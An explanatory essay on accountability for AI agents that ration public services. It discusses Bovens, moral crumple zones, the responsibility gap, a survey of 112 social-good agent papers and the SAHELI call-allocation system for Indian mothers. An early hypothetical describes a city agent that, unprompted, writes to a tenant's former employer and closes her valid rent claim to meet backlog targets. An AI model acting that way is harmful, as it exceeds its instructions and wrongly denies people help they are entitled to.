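# Accountability for AI agents that plan, allocate or persuade on behalf of affected communities

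## AI agents, accountability and three questions to ask

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Governments, charities and campaign groups have begun to try agents, and simpler automated systems, to ration public services, run administrative procedures and persuade people to support a cause. These systems affect patients, benefit claimants, voters and residents, most of whom had no part in commissioning them. Accountability requires someone to explain what happened to these people, and gives someone else the power to question that explanation, judge it and impose consequences.

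### From advice to action

Researchers differ over how much independence makes a system an agent. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that plan for themselves and carry out multi-step actions with little or no human input. It describes older agents as performing specific tasks by following set instructions.

Suppose a tenant who has lost her job applies to her city for help with the rent. The city could use software only to predict the likelihood of an error in each application, leaving a caseworker to read the score, open the file and decide. It could give the software a larger role by having it recommend a refusal, which the caseworker then confirms or overrides (replaces with a different decision). The city could also reverse the default, so that the software sends the refusal at midnight unless the caseworker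 stops it.

Now suppose the city installs an agent and gives it the goal of clearing the backlog within ten working days while keeping overpayments below 2%. The agent reads the tenant's file and looks up her wages in a payroll database, where last month's salary still appears. It emails her former employer, gets no reply in three days, closes the claim for lack of evidence and sends her a letter. No official told it to write to the employer or to count the lack of a reply against her.

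These arrangements differ by degree. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) borrows a ten-level scale from engineering research, running from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A program that refuses every claim above an income limit, with no human involved, also sits near the top of that scale, but it is not an agent because somebody wrote the rule and fixed each step in advance. An agent carries out a series of actions that nobody specified, though a rationing system can do a great deal of harm without being an agent.

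*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the worries of people who govern AI inside large organisations, distinguishes language models, which need a human to act on their output, from agents, which can act by themselves, even on misinformation. The difference matters in the case of the stale payroll record, where a caseworker who saw only a high risk score might have telephoned the tenant and cleared the matter up. The agent closes the claim itself, and the tenant learns of the error when she reads the decision.

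### What accountability consists of

Accountability has no single agreed meaning. Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Their own paper, *Designing for Accountable Agents*, is about whether software agents could themselves give accounts. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and offered a narrow definition that one can check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

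In the tenant's case, the actor is the city's housing department or its director. The forum could be a tribunal, an ombudsman or a city council committee. The department must be obliged, even if only informally, to appear before the forum, and it must give reasons. A press release about faster processing would not meet that requirement. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone. But he still required the possibility of consequences, arguing that without it an official is merely providing information.

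Consequences for the actor do not by themselves repair the harm to the tenant. The director might resign while the tenant's claim stays closed. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: redress, which here means reopening the claim and paying it; compensation for the harm; sanctions on those responsible; and a guarantee of non-repetition, through changed procedures or training.

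People confuse accountability with several related ideas, the closest of which is responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish causal responsibility (a person played a part in the events), moral responsibility (others would be right to blame or praise that person) and role responsibility (the duties that come with a job). The director of the housing department could be responsible in all three senses and never have to explain herself, because no forum calls on her to do so.

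Transparency can inform a forum but does not create one. If the city publishes the agent's complete logs, the tenant can read how it closed her claim and still have nobody to take them to. Cranefield and Oren report that the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguishes between an institution that only releases information, one that must also answer questions, and one on which someone can impose sanctions or compensation. Only the last is subject to hard accountability.

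Participation differs from accountability in its timing. A city that consults tenants before it buys the agent may well get a better agent, but Bovens treats consultation as separate from accountability because it comes before the conduct and involves no justification, judgement or consequences. Legal liability, the duty to pay or accept a penalty under the law, is one possible consequence.

### Goals, evaluation and failure

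A system of this sort usually involves five parties. The developer builds the model or product, and the deployer, in this case the city, puts it to use. A funder, perhaps a national ministry or a foundation, pays for it and wants figures in return. The front-line worker deals with the public and can often override the system. The affected people are those whose services, money, opinions or data the system acts on, whether or not they use it themselves. One organisation may fill two of these roles.

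For any particular system it is worth asking who sets the goal, who evaluates the outcome and who bears the failure.

Setting the goal means deciding what the system should achieve and how to score success. The city in the example chose the backlog and the overpayment rate. Both are proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for the outcome people care about, presumably that tenants in trouble keep their homes. The agent's worst mistake, wrongly closing a claim like the tenant's, improves both measures because the claim leaves the backlog and can never be an overpayment.

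If the department also uses those numbers to evaluate the outcome, it will report a success in good faith. The tenant knows the one fact that would correct the record, that her employer stopped trading a month ago. Whether it counts depends on contestability, meaning her practical ability to challenge the decision and get it corrected. A right to appeal through an online form within ten days may be useless to her. Poorly documented failures also hurt the next city. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a survey of research on agents for social good, points out that a failed deployment can reveal missing infrastructure or community mistrust that no simulation would show, if somebody writes it up.

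Bearing a failure is different from facing consequences for it in Bovens's sense, and problems often arise when the two fall on different people. The tenant falls into rent arrears and may be evicted. The department may face an awkward hearing, and the developer may face nothing if it has already been paid. Those with the power to change the system then have little stake in doing so.

Tenants do not give the agent its instructions, partly because whoever configures an agent sets its goal, and the buyer decides who configures it. A dissatisfied customer can cancel a commercial assistant, but tenants did not buy this agent and cannot apply to a different city's housing department.

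In a democracy the tenant does have some indirect influence over the goal. Bovens describes a chain of delegation in which voters give authority to representatives, who pass most of it to ministers, who pass much of it to civil servants. Each group answers to the one that gave it authority. The tenant is one of very many voters at the start of this chain, and she receives the letter at the end of it. She can hardly use a vote every four years to object to a three-day limit on an employer's reply. Children and non-citizens usually lack even that vote, and people who depend on a foreign charity have no such chain.

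There is a fair argument against letting individual claimants set the rule for allocating money, because money is short, claimants compete for it, and nobody should write the rule that decides her own case. But that argument does not justify excluding claimants as a group from discussing what the rule is for.

### Four ways accountability fails

The oldest difficulty is that too many people contribute to an outcome. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes public organisations whose conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because officials inherit rules they did not make, add some of their own and leave before the results are known. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left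 the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

AI agents increase the number of influences on an outcome. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the developer's or deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and whatever emerges when the agent uses tools or interacts with other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any force.

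Bovens sets out four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or its head, or any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Individual accountability is the fairest and the hardest to carry out. Holding the organisation to account is the most practical, because a tribunal can order the housing department to reopen the claim without finding out which official set the agent's target for clearing the backlog. This works less well when the people involved belong to separate organisations. The city can blame the developer, the developer can blame the city's settings, and both can blame the funder's targets.

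People may also blame the wrong person. Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. Her fullest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control passed suddenly to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew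 about the icing fault and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

Elish does not claim that the pilots did nothing wrong or that every automated system produces a crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because months of inquiry had preceded the publicity. Her evidence concerns press coverage and public perception of accidents with physical machines, so applying it to welfare offices is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A caseworker who oversees the city's agent with an override button and must check 960 closures in an eight-hour shift has only 30 seconds for each, but when the tenant's story reaches the newspapers, the log will record that a human approved the closure.

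A third kind of failure can arise when a machine learns while in use. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we may justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. That arrangement no longer works if the machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing considerable loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had altered its own settings, and the operator did nothing unusual. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility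 gap, in which nobody can justly be blamed.

His argument depends largely on agents learning during operation, which not every agent does. But he adds that the maker of an autonomous agent gives up part of the control to the agent's surroundings, and that the agent acts where its maker cannot see it. This applies to the city's agent even if the agent never changes. Its developer never saw the tenant's file, the out-of-date payroll entry or the employer's defunct mailbox.

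Finally, a forum may exist but have no power to act. Audit offices and many ombudsmen expose mismanagement and propose improvements they cannot enforce. Bovens still counts them as accountability forums because a parliament can take up their findings and put pressure on a minister. Without that link, they would provide little accountability. He is more doubtful about public panels, interest groups and associations of clients, which often have no way to pass judgement or impose sanctions. Deployers are likely to set up exactly these bodies for affected communities. A tenants' panel may receive the agent's error figures each quarter, ask good questions and perhaps get some answers, but the department can still carry on as before.

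### Gaps as organisational choices

Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take the responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think nothing can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, and places various constructive proposals between them. For public services, the strongest reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine.

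Lauwaert and Oimann make the point with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. She knows she could have a seizure at any time but drives anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. She had no control at the moment of the accident, yet most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and took it. Responsibility therefore doesn't require control at the time of the harm. A city is in the same position if it knows, or should have known, that its agent will sometimes close valid claims. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there can be a real gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but wrongful refusal is one of the most foreseeable harms a benefits system can cause.

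Organisations also make the choices that determine how large the gap becomes. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) lists them: whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that the failure appears whenever automated decisions outpace the capacity to oversee them, even if every operator is well trained and alert. Better training would not help the caseworker with her 960 closures. The city could slow the agent down, hire more staff or admit that nobody reviews the decisions. Each option has drawbacks, and by keeping a nominal reviewer the city avoids saying which drawbacks it has accepted.

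This reply is mostly right, but it leaves two problems. Regulators tend to place responsibility on the deployer, while the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* say that deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and its decisions. The organisation is also held to account mainly after the incident, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* observes, and by then the tenant may have lost her home.

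Matthias describes a case in which it is hard to put a human back in charge. A program diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas where no senior pathologist is available, so requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which cause patients fear and expense. In a footnote, Matthias says that society decides to accept such risky technology because the benefits outweigh the dangers. In his example, however, the programmer decides how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid a missed cancer, and the patients have no part in that decision.

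## What 112 research papers say about the people their agents would serve

Matthias's cancer program was at least meant for a particular setting and group of patients. Most researchers who propose AI agents for the public good are less specific. In May 2026 Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles published *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, a survey of 112 papers on such agents from 2015 to 2026. In 82 of the papers (73%), the title and abstract give no geographic setting. Only 28 (25%) report a deployment or even a small-scale test.

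The survey covers research proposals, so it shows whom researchers have in mind when they design agents and how they try to prove that a design works. Its authors acknowledge that it doesn't measure how deployed systems affected people.

### How the authors chose and labelled the papers

The authors organised their search around the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 United Nations aims that include ending poverty, climate action, and peace, justice and strong institutions. For each goal, they searched four academic databases for applications, such as clinical triage agents, and for tasks, such as persuasion and resource allocation, and found 177 candidate papers. Two language models then read every title and abstract. The authors dropped 55 papers that both models judged not to describe an agent, eight more after a human review, and two that dated from before 2015.

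They define an agent loosely, as any system that performs or supports goal-directed behaviour over time, including one that only helps a person decide. The 112 papers therefore include ten on simulation agents and seven on teams of humans and AI, as well as others on systems that would act by themselves.

The two models labelled each paper in eight fields, including its goals, geographic focus, type of agent, level of autonomy, method of evaluation and deployment status. Humans checked 50 of the papers and settled the models' disagreements on them. For the other 62, the authors used the label from whichever model they considered more suitable for the field. They put the total number of disagreements at about 400 out of 896 labels, too many to settle by hand.

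Agreement between the two models is limited evidence that a label is correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. A single model can also be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of repeated attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Labelling an abstract is much easier than answering such questions, so neither error rate applies to the survey. The main risk is in the 55 papers that both models rejected. For example, both could have wrongly rejected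 a paper on a benefits agent because it described the agent as "decision support".

Geography received more care. Agreement with the human labels on this field was only moderate in the 50-paper check, but the authors then checked by hand whether the title or abstract of each of the 112 papers gave any geographic focus. The 73% figure is therefore fairly secure for titles and abstracts, though some of the 82 papers may well name a place in the full text.

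### Where the agents would work

Of the 30 papers that mention a geographic scope, 16 claim a global or very broad one. The other 14, one in eight of the whole collection, name a specific country, city, region or population.

The authors consider claiming global scope worse than not mentioning place, because it means claiming that a system would work everywhere. An agent that settles rent disputes depends on tenancy law, on whether the courts keep electronic records and on whether tenants have any right to legal help, all of which differ between countries. Place also matters for accountability in Bovens's sense, because a researcher who names no city has no particular tribunal, ombudsman or council in mind that could hear a tenant's complaint.

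The survey's main finding is that researchers fail to name a location more often for some goals than for others. The survey sorts the papers into three groups and counts how many in each name any location, including "global".

| Group of goals | Any geography, including "global" | Concrete place or population only |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and social (such as education, work, inequality, peace and institutions) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
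| Health and welfare (poverty, hunger, health) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Physical and ecological (such as water, energy, cities, climate) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

If the three groups behaved alike, a difference as large as the one in the middle column would turn up by chance about once in 80 surveys. Goal 16, peace and institutions, attracted more papers than any other goal (39), but only five of them (13%) specified any geography, compared with 61% of the papers on climate action. The survey calls this "moral abstraction" and interprets it as a sign that researchers treat good government as the same everywhere, while accepting that health and climate problems are tied to particular places. If so, researchers have it backwards, because institutions depend more than almost anything else on local law and politics.

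The evidence for this is weaker than the authors suggest. The middle column has enough papers for a meaningful comparison, but it counts the word "global", which the authors regard as the opposite of naming a place. Climate researchers have an obvious reason to use that word. The right-hand column uses the authors' preferred definition, but the comparison there rests on only nine papers. If the groups named places at the same rate, each would be expected to contain fewer than five place-naming papers, which is below the usual minimum for the statistical test the authors ran.

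The total of nine is also wrong, because the authors say elsewhere that 14 papers name a concrete place or population. The comparison omits five of them, perhaps because the two counts treat large regions differently. If all five belonged to the institutional group, its rate would be 11%, about the same as the ecological group's 12%.

The authors repeated the comparison with different groupings. For ecological papers, the direction of the result did not hold in some of the eight versions, although the authors report that it held in all of them. When they moved the goal on sustainable cities into the institutional group, all three ecological papers that name a concrete place moved with it, leaving none of the eight ecological papers and three of the 64 institutional papers naming one. When they looked only at the 49 papers with a single goal, no ecological or institutional paper named a concrete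 place. Under the strict definition, the only remaining difference is between health papers and the rest, and it comes from at most six health papers.

One of their statements is too strong. They write that no paper proposing an agent for peace, justice or governance names a concrete place, but their own figures for goal 16 show one paper in 39 that does. The mismatch arises because they sorted each paper by its lowest-numbered goal, though many papers address several. A study of a rent-support agent in a named city, aimed at both poverty (goal 1) and strong institutions (goal 16), would count as a health and welfare paper. One in 39 is still a very low rate, and would have been enough to support their point.

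Part of the gap may also arise because researchers tend not to name countries they expect readers to assume. Castro Torres (2024), in *Revisiting North-South Disparities in Naming Practices*, examined 11.9 million articles in the social sciences and history whose abstracts mention a country. Articles about the United States were the least likely to repeat the country's name in the title. Articles about China were 1.8 to 2.7 times as likely to do so, depending on the discipline. If researchers who write about institutions mostly have American or European ones in mind, while those who write about poverty and disease more often study poorer countries, this habit would produce some of the gap even without any theory of good government.

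The match is imperfect because Castro Torres measured omissions from titles, while the survey would have counted a country named in the abstract. The explanation is also no excuse, because a housing department in Nairobi that adopts an agent designed around American eviction courts gets the American assumptions whether or not the designers noticed them.

### Who has tried them

The finding on trials is probably more important for accountability. The authors classed 46 papers as purely conceptual and 33 as simulation only. Another 23 report a small-scale test, ranging from studies with recruited volunteers to small working pilots. Five (4.5% of the total) report a field deployment.

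A simulation can show that several agents coordinate without getting in each other's way, but finding out whether an overworked caseworker will read an agent's reasons before giving approval, or whether a tenant will manage to get a wrong decision changed, requires trying the system with real people.

The authors found no statistically significant differences in trial rates between the parts of the field they compared, and they conclude that the shortage of trials is "a field-wide condition". Researchers who specified a geography had tried their systems in 29% of cases, compared with 25% for those who did not. The rate was 26% for agents built on language models and 22% for older designs, and it hardly changed after 2023.

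That goes too far, because with only 28 trials to compare, the authors could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The labels are also uncertain, since the models' deployment labels differed for 62 of the papers and nobody resolved the differences, although the authors consider this one of their more reliable fields. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then compared the statistical conclusions those labels supported with the ones human labels supported. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models they tried, led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Across the models, missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. So the survey rules out little more than a very large difference between the kinds of research it compared.

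The low rate of trials in academic papers is also a poor guide to how many agents are in use. The review acknowledges that it may have missed government pilots and charities' own reports, and its search terms probably missed some community projects too. Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argues that the small organisations doing the most useful work never call it "AI for social good". In *AI for Good*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane (2026) says that they build technology because their communities need it and get little credit for it. She doesn't estimate how many such projects exist, but if she is right, a search based on United Nations vocabulary would favour researchers who make large claims over people who build technology for their own communities.

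### The five accountability gaps

Nemkova and colleagues draw five accountability gaps from the survey:

- **Neglected goals.** Researchers concentrate on a few goals and do not explain why. Goal 16 has 39 papers, while gender equality and clean energy have one each.
- **Missing places.** Most abstracts name no setting, which makes it hard to tell whom a system would affect or whether it could work there.
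- **Too little testing with real users.** Eleven papers report a user study and five a field study.
- **Unexplained autonomy and design.** Researchers seldom justify why a system needs to be an agent, why it needs several agents working together, or where its authority stops and a human's begins.
- **Poor records of failure.** Researchers publish prototypes that work and rarely describe harms, failed trials or decisions not to deploy.

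The authors counted goals, places and tests directly, though the distribution of goals depends partly on the search terms they chose for each one. They have only indirect evidence on autonomy. The two models' labels for it had an agreement score of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was the lowest score of any field. The authors infer that researchers describe autonomy vaguely, which is likely, but unclear labelling instructions would also lower the score. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 112 systems would act with limited human direction.

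The survey's weakest claim is that papers rarely discuss harms or failed trials. None of its eight fields recorded whether a paper did so, and it relied on titles and abstracts, where few researchers would mention a failure. The claim may be right, since journals have long preferred results that worked, but the survey did not measure it. Incident reports are a better source on failures in systems already in use.

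The authors also recommend that affected people help define the problem, set the criteria for success and decide whether the system should exist at all. This is good advice, and projects such as those in Pittsburgh and Amsterdam provide some evidence for it. But the survey didn't record whether researchers consulted the people concerned, so it doesn't show how often they already do.

### What the reporting standard would make authors write

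The authors propose that every paper on agents for social good should report five things. Here is an invented abstract of the kind they have in mind:

> Unfair evictions weaken institutions worldwide. We present a team of four language-model agents that resolves rent disputes. The agents gather evidence, propose a settlement and notify both parties. In 10,000 simulated disputes, they reached a settlement 43% faster than existing methods. Our results show the promise of agentic AI for Sustainable Development Goal 16.

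The survey would record this as a paper on peace and institutions, with a global scope and no trial outside a simulation. To meet the standard, the paper would have to include something like the following.

| What the standard requires | What the authors might have to write |
|---|---|
| Target context and affected community | We designed the system for private tenants in Lyon who have fallen behind on rent and have no lawyer. |
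| Social claim and supporting evidence | The agents settle simulated disputes faster. We have no evidence that fewer tenants lose their homes. |
| Stakeholders' role in defining the problem and in oversight | Two landlords' associations advised us. No tenant helped to choose the goal, and none will oversee the system. |
| Reasons for the autonomy and design, including how people detect failures and contest decisions | The agents send offers without human approval, because approval would cancel the gain in speed. A tenant has 14 days to ask for a human mediator. |
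| Limitations and ways the system fails | In 600 simulated disputes, the agents treated a missing receipt as proof that the tenant had not paid. |

The new version is much more useful, though less impressive. It tells readers that landlords influenced the goal, that speed was used as a proxy for justice, and that the agents make the mistake most likely to hurt a tenant who keeps poor records. A city official thinking of buying the system would know what to ask. None of the additions requires a new experiment, although the second would probably make the authors feel they should run one.

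The standard requires disclosure but sets no minimum, so authors who consulted no tenants can comply by saying so. A journal's reviewers could reject the paper for the lack of consultation, which would make them a forum of sorts, but they answer to other researchers, and tenants have no way to reach them. A ministry or company that builds an agent without publishing a paper would not have to report anything.

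The standard also omits who is responsible when harm occurs. In their longer recommendations, Nemkova and colleagues ask researchers to specify how they assign this responsibility. The five-item version drops this request and keeps only how failures are detected and how people can contest a decision. The tenants in Lyon might therefore learn that they have 14 days to object, but not who would pay for their hotel if the objection came too late. A sixth item on responsibility would fix this.

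Birhane wants governments to demand sound evidence of the benefits before they adopt these systems. A government can refuse to buy, which is a stronger sanction than anything a journal has. Her more basic objection is that ending hunger or widening access to education takes political will and negotiation, which no technology supplies. A researcher could honestly fill in every row of the table for an agent that settles rent disputes in a city whose real problem is a shortage of homes. The standard requires researchers to report what part tenants played in defining the problem, but not to ask tenants whether they would rather have the agent or the money it costs.

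## Choosing which mothers in India receive a health worker's call

Only five of those 112 papers report a field deployment. SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend") was a system for choosing which pregnant women and new mothers in India should get a phone call from a health worker. ARMMAN, an Indian charity for maternal and child health, developed it with researchers from Google and Harvard. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), the project began in spring 2020 and the system was in use from April 2022 to summer 2025.

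ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends each woman a recorded message of one or two minutes every week, from pregnancy until her child's first birthday. The messages cover subjects such as nutrition, breastfeeding and supplements. About nine in ten of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. A health worker can help by calling to encourage the woman, answer her questions, move the messages to a better time of day or change their language.

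The charity has far too few staff to call everyone. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 200,000 women are enrolled at any one time and that staff can make 1,000 live calls a week. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20,000 women were joining each month in 2023. A thousand calls a week is roughly 4,300 a month, so even if each woman got at most one call, nearly four in five would never get one.

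SAHELI drew up the weekly list of women to call, and health workers made the calls. It was therefore an allocation system rather than an AI agent that acts by itself. But the health workers tried to reach everyone on the list up to three times, so in practice the ranking determined who got help.

### How the system scored a phone call

The researchers treated the choice as a "restless bandit" problem, named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler with a few coins must choose which machines in a row to play. In the ordinary version of the problem, a machine changes only when someone plays it. In the restless version, machines also change on their own, just as a mother may stop listening, or start again, whether or not anyone calls her.

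SAHELI's version has these parts:

- Each week a woman is in one of two states. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise.
- The charity can take one of two actions for each woman, calling her or not calling her.
- It can make at most K calls a week.
- It earns a reward of 1 for each woman who is engaging that week and 0 for each woman who is not.

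The aim is to maximize total reward over many weeks, with later weeks counting for less. This requires four probabilities for each woman: her chances of listening next week from each of the two states, with and without a call.

Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once would take an impractical amount of computing. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that makes it possible to score each woman separately. If somebody paid the charity a subsidy for every week it didn't call a woman, her Whittle index would be the smallest subsidy that made not calling her as good as calling her. The index is higher when a call would achieve more. Each week the K women with the highest indices go on the list.

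The calculation is simple if the charity looks only one week ahead and counts next week's listening at 0.9 of this week's:

index = 0.9 × (chance of listening with a call − chance without a call)

Take three invented women, none of whom listened this week.

| Woman | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Bina | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Chitra | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

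The charity can make only one call, so it rings Asha. It passes over Bina because she may well start listening again without a call. It also passes over Chitra, the least likely of the three to listen, because a call would probably not change that. Her husband may take the family's only phone to work, for example. A home visit might help her a great deal, but the index measures only the effect of a phone call.

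Tambe and Taneja write in *Making every call count*, Google's public account of the work, that the model identified the participants "most at risk of disengaging". Ranking women by that risk would put Chitra first. The index instead ranks them by how much difference a call would make, which is a sensible way to ration calls but is not the same as finding the women in most trouble.

The real index also includes the weeks after next, so a call scores higher if the mother is likely to keep listening. Suppose a call has the same immediate effect on Asha and Divya, but once they are listening, Asha has a 0.9 chance of listening the week after and Divya has only a 0.2 chance. If the charity never rings either of them again, including all the later weeks raises Asha's score to 0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1)), or about 1.29, and Divya's to 0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.1)), or about 0.40. The inner brackets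 hold the difference between a listener's and a non-listener's chance of listening the following week.

A woman who has just enrolled has no listening history, so the researchers had to estimate her probabilities from other women's. For the first trial, Mate, Madaan and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by how their listening changed from week to week without calls (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). They then placed each new woman in a group using registration details such as age, education, income, number of children and who owned the phone. Everyone in a group got the same probabilities, so there were only 80 possible scores, one for each group and state. Two women with the same details who both missed this week's messages scored the same, even if one had listened for months.

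Whittle's method also assumes that the planner can act on the same person repeatedly, but in the deployed system each woman could receive at most one call. The method therefore doesn't consider whether that call would do more good next month. In a simulation of 200 sleep apnoea patients who could each receive one intervention, Xiong and colleagues found that the Whittle ranking achieved 46% of the best possible reward. They built the example to expose this weakness, so the figure doesn't measure how much benefit SAHELI lost.

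### Training a model for the decision

Early versions of SAHELI worked in two stages. A model learned to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible, and a separate calculation turned them into a list. The researchers later switched to decision-focused learning, which trains the model to make predictions that produce a better list.

A model with more accurate predictions can still lead to a worse choice of whom to call. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening by 0.40 and another's by 0.30, and there is only one call to make. If a model predicts gains of 0.34 and 0.36, each prediction is off by only 0.06, but the call goes to the wrong woman. If a second model predicts 0.60 and 0.10, each prediction is off by 0.20, but the call goes to the right one. Decision-focused learning favours the second model, even though training for accuracy would favour the first.

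In training, a neural network predicts the probabilities from a woman's registration details, and the program computes the Whittle indices and the calls that would follow. It then uses past records to estimate how much listening those calls would have produced, which is called off-policy evaluation because the charity chose its past calls by a different rule. Finally, the program adjusts the network's settings to raise the estimate. To calculate how the settings affect listening, it multiplies four rates of change: listening with respect to the choice of calls, the choice with respect to the indices, the indices with respect to the probabilities, and the probabilities with respect to the settings.

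The first lesson Verma and colleagues draw in their 2026 account is to put the quality of decisions ahead of accurate prediction. This is good advice for a charity with a fixed number of calls, but it makes decisions harder to explain later, because the probabilities in a woman's record may be badly wrong without anyone counting that as a fault. It also makes the choice of reward more important, since the model's whole purpose is now to increase it.

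### Did women keep listening?

In the 2021 trial, which lasted seven weeks, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of almost equal size. Health workers made no extra calls to the first group. In the second, they called about 225 women a week, selected by the index. In the third, they called the same number in order of enrolment, a method known as round robin. By the end, about 20% of the women in each of the two calling groups had received a call.

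The researchers counted "engagement drops" by adding up, across all weeks, how far the number of women listening had fallen since the start. The group without extra calls had 1,944 drops. The index group had 622 fewer, a 32% reduction (p = 0.044). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. The round robin group had 101 fewer drops than the group without extra calls, a 5% reduction that could easily be chance (p = 0.74).

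The most important comparison is between the two groups that received calls, because they differed only in how mothers were chosen. The index group had 28% fewer drops than the round-robin group, with a p-value of 0.098. Most researchers require a p-value below 0.05, but Mate and colleagues call the result significant under a looser limit of 0.1. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that well-chosen calls work better than no calls, and weaker evidence that choosing by the index works better than taking turns.

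The 622 drops also count weeks rather than women. ARMMAN made about 1,575 calls to the index group, or about two and a half for each extra week in which one woman listened for 30 seconds. Some of the benefit may have come after the seven-week count ended.

A later trial tested decision-focused learning on 9,000 women, again in three equal groups. Health workers made 300 calls a week to each of two groups for six weeks. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 of the 1,765 drops that occurred without calls (31%), compared with 181 (10%) for the two-stage model. Verma and colleagues once describe the 560 as the difference between the two models, but their percentages fit only if it is the total that decision-focused learning prevented. They give no p-value for the difference between the models.

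The two-stage approach had cut drops by 32% in 2021. It cut them by only 10% in the second trial, although there were enough calls for up to 60% of the group. The details of the model may have changed, and the women were different. Whatever the reason, a charity elsewhere could not safely expect the 31% from the second trial.

### From listening to health

Before SAHELI, ARMMAN had evidence that its recorded messages improved mothers' knowledge and the care of their babies, but that didn't mean a few more seconds of listening would do the same. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, acknowledge that researchers had always judged SAHELI by how much mothers listened.

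The researchers' own study enrolled 60,464 women in 2022. The calls clearly increased listening, by an average of about seven seconds per message over the next 12 messages. Staff then surveyed women who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only women whose listening had improved relative to others after the call, and matched each with a similar woman who had received no call. Even among these 218 favourably chosen pairs, the overall difference in survey scores was not significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when the researchers included everyone. They attributed this to small samples and inconsistent answers, and redesigned the survey.

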